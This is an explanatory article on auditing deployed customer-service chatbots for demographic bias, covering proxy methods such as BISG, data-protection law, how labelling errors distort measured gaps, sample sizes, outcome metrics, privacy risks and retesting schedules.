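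An airline knows many passengers' nationalities from their passports, and a bank may know its customers' from identity checks, but a shop usually has only a name, an address and whatever the customer typed. To check its chatbot for discrimination, the shop can ask customers about themselves or estimate their demographic group from names and addresses. It can also compare the chatbot's responses to different ways of writing instead of different groups of people, or send the live chatbot test conversations from invented customers.

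### Surveys, proxies, dialects and test customers

Asking customers for their demographic data gives the most accurate answers, but only from people who reply. In UK surveys, 65% of people said they would be comfortable giving the government demographic data to check whether services are fair, and 77% were not concerned about sharing it in a job application. People were most reluctant to share it with big technology and social media companies. The UK government warns that people from groups that have faced discrimination may be especially likely to opt out, which would make the sample unrepresentative. A survey at the end of a chat also misses everyone who gave up earlier, so it is better to email a random sample of all customers who started a conversation.

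A proxy, such as a surname, lets the deployer estimate a group membership it did not record. The best-known American method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname and address with census figures:

P(race | surname, place) = P(race | surname) × P(place | race) / (the sum of the same product over all races)

Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname are Black and 60% are white, and a neighbourhood is home to 0.03% of the country's Black population and 0.01% of its white population. For a customer with that surname and address, multiplying the two percentages for each race gives 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012 for Black and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for white. The probability that she is Black is therefore 0.012/(0.012 + 0.006), or 67%. The formula assumes that surname and address are unrelated among people of the same race. That is often false. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based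 Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) points out that relatives who share a surname may live near one another.

Large companies already use proxies for users' demographics. *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (Imana, Korolova and Heidemann, 2024) reports that Meta uses BISG to estimate the racial makeup of an advert's audience and LinkedIn infers gender from first names and age from graduation dates. Airbnb has people judge users' perceived race from their names and photos. Perceived race may be more useful to Airbnb than actual race, because a host who discriminates is reacting to the name and photo.

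If a chatbot receives customers' names and the deployer suspects that the model responds differently to certain names, it can compare the answers given to customers with typically Muslim names and those with typically English names, whatever their actual religion. To check for a problem with dialect, it can compare answers to questions that leave out the word "is" with answers to questions that include it. Neither comparison requires guessing anyone's race or religion, and both measure something the model receives. But they do not show how many Black or Muslim customers got worse service, and software that sorts messages by dialect also makes mistakes.

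A deployer can run conversations as test customers, whose identities it knows because it made them up. This repeats the counterfactual tests from before launch on the live system, with its current model, filters and search index. The deployer needs dummy accounts and orders, so that a test doesn't trigger a real refund, and it should leave the test traffic out of its customer statistics. The method uses nobody's sensitive data and works even for a company with few customers. However, it covers only the requests the deployer chose, so the deployer should regularly add new ones from recent conversations.

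### What the law allows

EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, such as religion and ethnic origin. Sex and nationality are not special categories, so a company can compare men with women under the ordinary rules.

The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems use special categories of personal data to look for bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment to the Act, extended this to deployers of any AI system, on the grounds that their actions can also cause bias. Using the data must be "strictly necessary" to deal with bias that is likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Worse service because of race clearly qualifies, but worse service because of religion would probably have to qualify as a harm to fundamental rights, since the EU's ban on religious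 discrimination covers work but not shopping.

The company must also meet six conditions, set out in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and the company applies strong security, including pseudonymisation.
3. Only authorised people have access, and the company documents that access.
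4. No other party receives or can access the data.
5. The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

The first condition suggests that a deployer should start with test customers and use real customers' data only for questions that tests cannot answer, such as which groups give up most often. The fourth condition may rule out sending data on customers' race or religion to a model provider for analysis. The article does not require anyone to look for bias.

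The guidance *What about fairness, bias and discrimination?*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, says British law has no condition specifically for using special category data, such as ethnicity or religion, to test for bias. But a company can often rely on a condition that covers monitoring equality of opportunity. The ICO's example is an organisation that asks a sample of job applicants about their religion, to check whether its CV-scoring software gives lower scores to applicants of some faiths. The UK government notes that this condition might let organisations collect such data without each person's consent, and that some wrongly believed the law banned collecting it. Demographic data inferred from a proxy will probably also count as personal data, and often as special category data, so guessing customers' ethnicity does not avoid these rules.

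In the United States, whether a company may ask customers their race depends on the business. Federal rules generally bar lenders from collecting an applicant's race or ethnicity, except for mortgages, where another law requires it. A bank may therefore be able to check its mortgage chatbot against recorded race but have to estimate race from proxies for its credit card chatbot. Regulators used proxies in a series of car-loan cases that began with Ally Bank in 2013, and critics questioned whether such estimates could support actions with large financial consequences. No similar federal rule stops an ordinary shop from asking, but many states' privacy laws require consent before a company processes data about race or religion.

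### How wrong labels hide a gap

Suppose a shop's chatbot completes 80% of tasks for group A and 85% for group B. The shop labels its customers with a proxy. Of the customers labelled A, 80% really belong to A and 20% to B. Of those labelled B, 90% belong to B and 10% to A. The shop then sees these completion rates:

labelled A: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 85% = 81.0%

labelled B: 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 85% = 84.5%

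The true gap of five points appears as 3.5, because each labelled group contains some members of the other. In general, let *a* be the share of A labels that are correct, *b* the share of B labels that are correct, and *p*₍A₎ and *p*₍B₎ the true completion rates. The observed gap is

[(1 − *b*)*p*₍A₎ + *b* *p*₍B₎] − [*a* *p*₍A₎ + (1 − *a*)*p*₍B₎] = (*a* + *b* − 1)(*p*₍B₎ − *p*₍A₎)

Here *a* + *b* − 1 is 0.7, so a true gap of 5 produces an observed gap of 0.7 × 5 = 3.5. A company that knows *a* and *b* can divide the observed gap by 0.7 to recover the true one.

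This assumes that mislabelled customers get the same service, on average, as the rest of their true group. It also requires *a* and *b* for the company's own customers, which depend on how common each group is. Proxies tend to work worst for small minorities. Suppose a proxy correctly labels 90% of the people in each group, but only 100 of 1,000 customers belong to A. It correctly labels 90 members of A, but it also labels 90 of the 900 members of B as A. Half the A labels are wrong, so a five-point gap would appear as about 2.4 points.

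Xin and colleagues checked a version of BISG that also uses first names against the self-reported race of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina. It was correct for 73.9% of the people it labelled Black and 86.1% of those it labelled white, but it labelled nearly a third of Black voters white. If a chatbot served Black customers five points worse than everyone else, comparing customers by these labels would show a gap of only about 3.2 points between Black and white customers, assuming the labelling errors were unrelated to service quality.

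In practice, the proxy's errors may be related to the outcome, which can make the measured gap too large. The researchers matched the voters to average car insurance premiums for their postcode, age and gender. By self-reported race, Black voters' premiums were $2.66 a month higher than white voters'. Random mislabelling would have reduced the measured gap to $1.71, but the proxy labels raised it to $3.42. The proxy relies partly on address, so it tends to label people in mostly Black areas as Black, and these areas can have higher premiums whoever lives there. A chatbot could produce the same effect if it handles African American English badly and that dialect is more common in mostly Black neighbourhoods. The Black customers whom the proxy mislabels as white may then be those who write in standard English and get better service.

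The results also depend on the analyst's choices. A company might label a customer only if the estimated probability is above 80%, which leaves out people with common names in mixed neighbourhoods. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) found that the error in the estimated gap is sensitive to this threshold, so an analyst could try several thresholds and report all the results. According to Xin and colleagues, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) later showed that an analyst using proxies can generally establish only a range of figures for the gap that are consistent with the data. Reporting a range such as zero to eight points is more honest than reporting a single figure of 3.5, though less satisfying.

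Imana and colleagues found that audits of advertising can miss bias if they don't account for labelling errors, especially when the sample or the bias is small. Correcting for known error rates made their audits more sensitive. A deployer could estimate the error rates for its own customers by asking a few thousand of them about their ethnicity and comparing their answers with the proxy's labels.

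### How much traffic a company needs

The number of conversations needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For failure rates of 10% and 13%, the result is about 1,770 conversations per group. The last column of the table uses the proxy above, which is right about 80% of the people it labels as the worse-served group and 90% of the others.

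| True failure rates | Conversations per group, identity known | Conversations per group, proxy labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 11% | 14,750 | 30,000 |
| 10% and 13% | 1,770 | 3,580 |
| 10% and 15% | 680 | 1,370 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 390 |

The proxy doubles the traffic required, because it reduces the gap to 0.7 of its size and the formula divides by the square of the gap. As in tests with recruited people, the company needs somewhat more traffic if the same customers keep coming back.

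A large bank can collect this many conversations in a day. But suppose a small shop has 2,000 conversations a month, and 5% of its customers belong to the group it is worried about. Even if it knows every customer's identity, it needs about 1,030 conversations from that group to detect a difference between failure rates of 10% and 13%. This is fewer than 1,770 because the other group is much larger. The shop gets about 100 conversations a month from the smaller group, so collecting enough takes about ten months, and by then it may be using a different model.

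A small firm that finds no significant gap in its logs has learned very little. It should get most of its evidence from test customers, because it controls how many there are. It can also have someone read fifty conversations in which customers seem to be struggling, which might reveal a fault that wouldn't show up in any statistic. Many small firms buy their chatbots from the same supplier, which could compare outcomes across all of them, though the EU's limits on sharing sensitive data would complicate this.

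### What to count

The most useful outcome to measure is whether the customer got what they came for, such as a refund, an appointment or a correct answer. Where possible, the deployer should check this against its own records, not the chatbot's closing message. It should also count how often customers come back about the same problem within a week, to find failures that looked like successes.

Other outcomes help explain a gap, such as refusals, messages blocked by a filter, searches that return nothing useful, requests to rephrase, transfers to staff and customers who leave midway. A chatbot that gives advice needs different measures, such as the average salary it suggests or how often it mentions shares. As in tests before launch, the deployer should choose a few main outcomes in advance to limit false alarms.

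Many companies rely on satisfaction scores, which can hide a large gap in failure rates between demographic groups. Suppose a chatbot fails in 10% of conversations with group A and 20% with group B. Customers rate one in five successful conversations, giving 4.5 stars on average, and one in twenty failed ones, giving 2 stars on average. From 1,000 conversations each, group A leaves 180 ratings after successes and 5 after failures, for an average of 4.43. Group B leaves 160 and 10, for an average of 4.35. Group B's failure rate is twice as high, but its average rating is only 0.08 stars lower.

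Complaints can also fail to reveal a gap in service between groups, since customers see only their own conversations. A customer with weak English may blame herself for a misunderstanding, or find the complaint form as hard to use as the chatbot. Deployers should still read complaints, which sometimes describe problems nobody thought to measure, but a lack of complaints from one group is not evidence that the chatbot served it well.

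### Why a gap in the logs may not be unequal treatment

A raw gap between groups' success rates in the logs can mix demand-side differences, in what customers ask for, with supply-side differences, in how the chatbot responds to their identity. Suppose a chatbot resolves 95% of delivery questions and 70% of refund disputes for both groups. If group A's conversations are 80% delivery questions and 20% disputes, while group B's are 60% and 40%, the overall success rate is 90% for group A and 85% for group B, even though the chatbot treats identical requests identically. Demand-side and supply-side differences can also offset each other, so equal overall rates do not rule out bias.

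In this example, the gap disappears when the deployer compares the groups separately on delivery questions and on disputes. But the deployer can adjust for too much. If it compares only customers who word their requests the same way, it removes the effect of dialect, which may be the failure it was looking for. And if group B has more refund disputes because the chatbot mishandled the group's earlier requests, adjusting for disputes hides those earlier mistakes.

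When a deployer changes its chatbot, it can check whether the change widened the gap between demographic groups by sending customers at random to the old or the new version. Both versions then get the same mix of people and requests, so if the gap is wider in the new version by more than chance would explain, the change caused it. This takes about four times as many conversations in total as measuring a single gap of the same size, and it does not show whether the old version was fair. Advertising audits use a similar method, running two adverts at the same time for the same audience. Who happens to be online affects both adverts equally, so a difference between their actual audiences must come from the platform's algorithm.

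### An audit of companion chatbots

*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyses real conversations by group. It covers about 47,000 messages between people and three chatbots. Users of Character.AI and Replika, which offer AI companions, donated their conversations. The rest came from 110 participants who talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4.1 once a week for four weeks.

The researchers sorted users' messages into five types, such as distress about an event or a request for help, and the replies into seven, such as advice, a follow-up question or agreement. Gemini 3 Flash labelled the full set, and its labels agreed with those of the two human annotators about as well as the annotators' labels agreed with each other. The researchers then estimated how likely each chatbot was to give each type of reply to each type of message. This removes some demand-side differences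 because it compares replies to people in similar situations. Their statistical method was fairly elaborate, but overall it predicted replies about as well as simple frequencies did, so a deployer with plenty of data could start by counting how often each type of reply follows each type of message.

When users expressed a belief about themselves or the world, GPT-4.1 was 19 percentage points more likely to agree with women than with men. This could be a serious problem if the belief is false or harmful, but the evidence is weak. The researchers made 518 comparisons between groups of users, including some very small groups, and treat the results as exploratory. Five differences survived the strictest correction for multiple comparisons, and all five concerned what people talked about, not their gender or age. The study did not compare users by race or religion. Its analysis of 47,000 messages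 was careful, but the messages came from only about 200 people, so it leaves open whether the chatbot treats demographic groups differently.

The evidence of change over time is stronger. GPT-4.1 became less likely to ask follow-up questions when users described inner distress, by about eight percentage points a week. The mix of message types did not measurably change, though what users disclosed within each type may have. The chatbot kept memory between sessions, so a test on new accounts would have missed the change. A deployer that uses memory should therefore also compare demographic groups among customers with weeks of history.

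### The privacy cost

To monitor real conversations, a company has to keep them, and removing names doesn't make them anonymous. For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected the full ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They removed the messages in which users stated demographic details about themselves, then used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from 2024, to predict each person's country, gender and age bracket from the rest. Its F1 scores were 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. When the model predicted country or gender correctly, the first 5% of the user's history was typically enough. Anyone who obtained a company's anonymised logs could try to infer users' demographics in the same way.

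Using such guesses as proxies when monitoring for bias can understate it. The model was right about only 76% of the people it labelled women and 79% of those it labelled men. By the formula above, a five-point gap would appear as about 2.8 points, even if the errors were random. The errors were not random, because the model tended to treat technical topics as a sign that the user was a man and fluent English as a sign that the user was American. It correctly identified only half of the women and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. If a chatbot served women worse on technical questions, the model would label many of the affected women as men, and the comparison would miss them.

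A company can limit the privacy risk by keeping demographic data in a separate system and giving analysts only totals for each group, leaving out groups small enough for someone to recognise a customer. It can also add up the probabilities that customers belong to each group, across thousands of customers, instead of labelling each one. Most importantly, data used to check for bias should never enter the account record that the chatbot reads, because it would give the model a new cue to the customer's identity.

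### When to rerun the tests

The ICO's *discrimination and bias* recommends a documented process for testing AI systems for discriminatory outputs. For a chatbot, a reasonable schedule would look like this:

| When | What to run |
|---|---|
| Every night | A fixed set of 200 test conversations per group, to catch large faults and unannounced changes |
| After a model change | The full set of test conversations with names, stated identities and dialects, including multi-turn tasks, plus a smaller test with recruited people |
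| After a change to the system prompt or filters | The full set on the old and new versions, with refusals counted as outcomes |
| After a change to memory or account data | Tests with identity cues in stored facts, on both new accounts and accounts with weeks of history |
| After a change to search or the product catalogue | Dialect tests that check whether the search finds the right products |
| Every three months | Real customers' outcomes by group, within each type of request |

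The nightly test is small, so it can reliably detect only large gaps, such as failure rates of 10% and 20%. At the usual 5% threshold, it would raise about 18 false alarms a year for each pair of groups. If the deployer repeats the test after every alarm and investigates only when the second run also finds a gap, the number falls to about one a year. Running the full set with 1,770 conversations per group would detect a gap between failure rates of 10% and 13%.

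Before it sees any results, the deployer should decide what will trigger an investigation. For most customer-service chatbots, a reasonable trigger would be a gap between demographic groups of at least three percentage points in task completion rates that chance is unlikely to explain. If the gap is that large but the sample is too small to rule out chance, the deployer should collect more data before dismissing the result. A bank might set a lower trigger for advice about loans, where small differences can cost customers a lot of money.

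For some failures, such as demeaning a customer's religion or refusing a service because of it, a single confirmed case should trigger an investigation. The deployer can look for the cause by swapping one component at a time. If the problem appeared right after an update and the old version is still available, the deployer should switch back to it while investigating.
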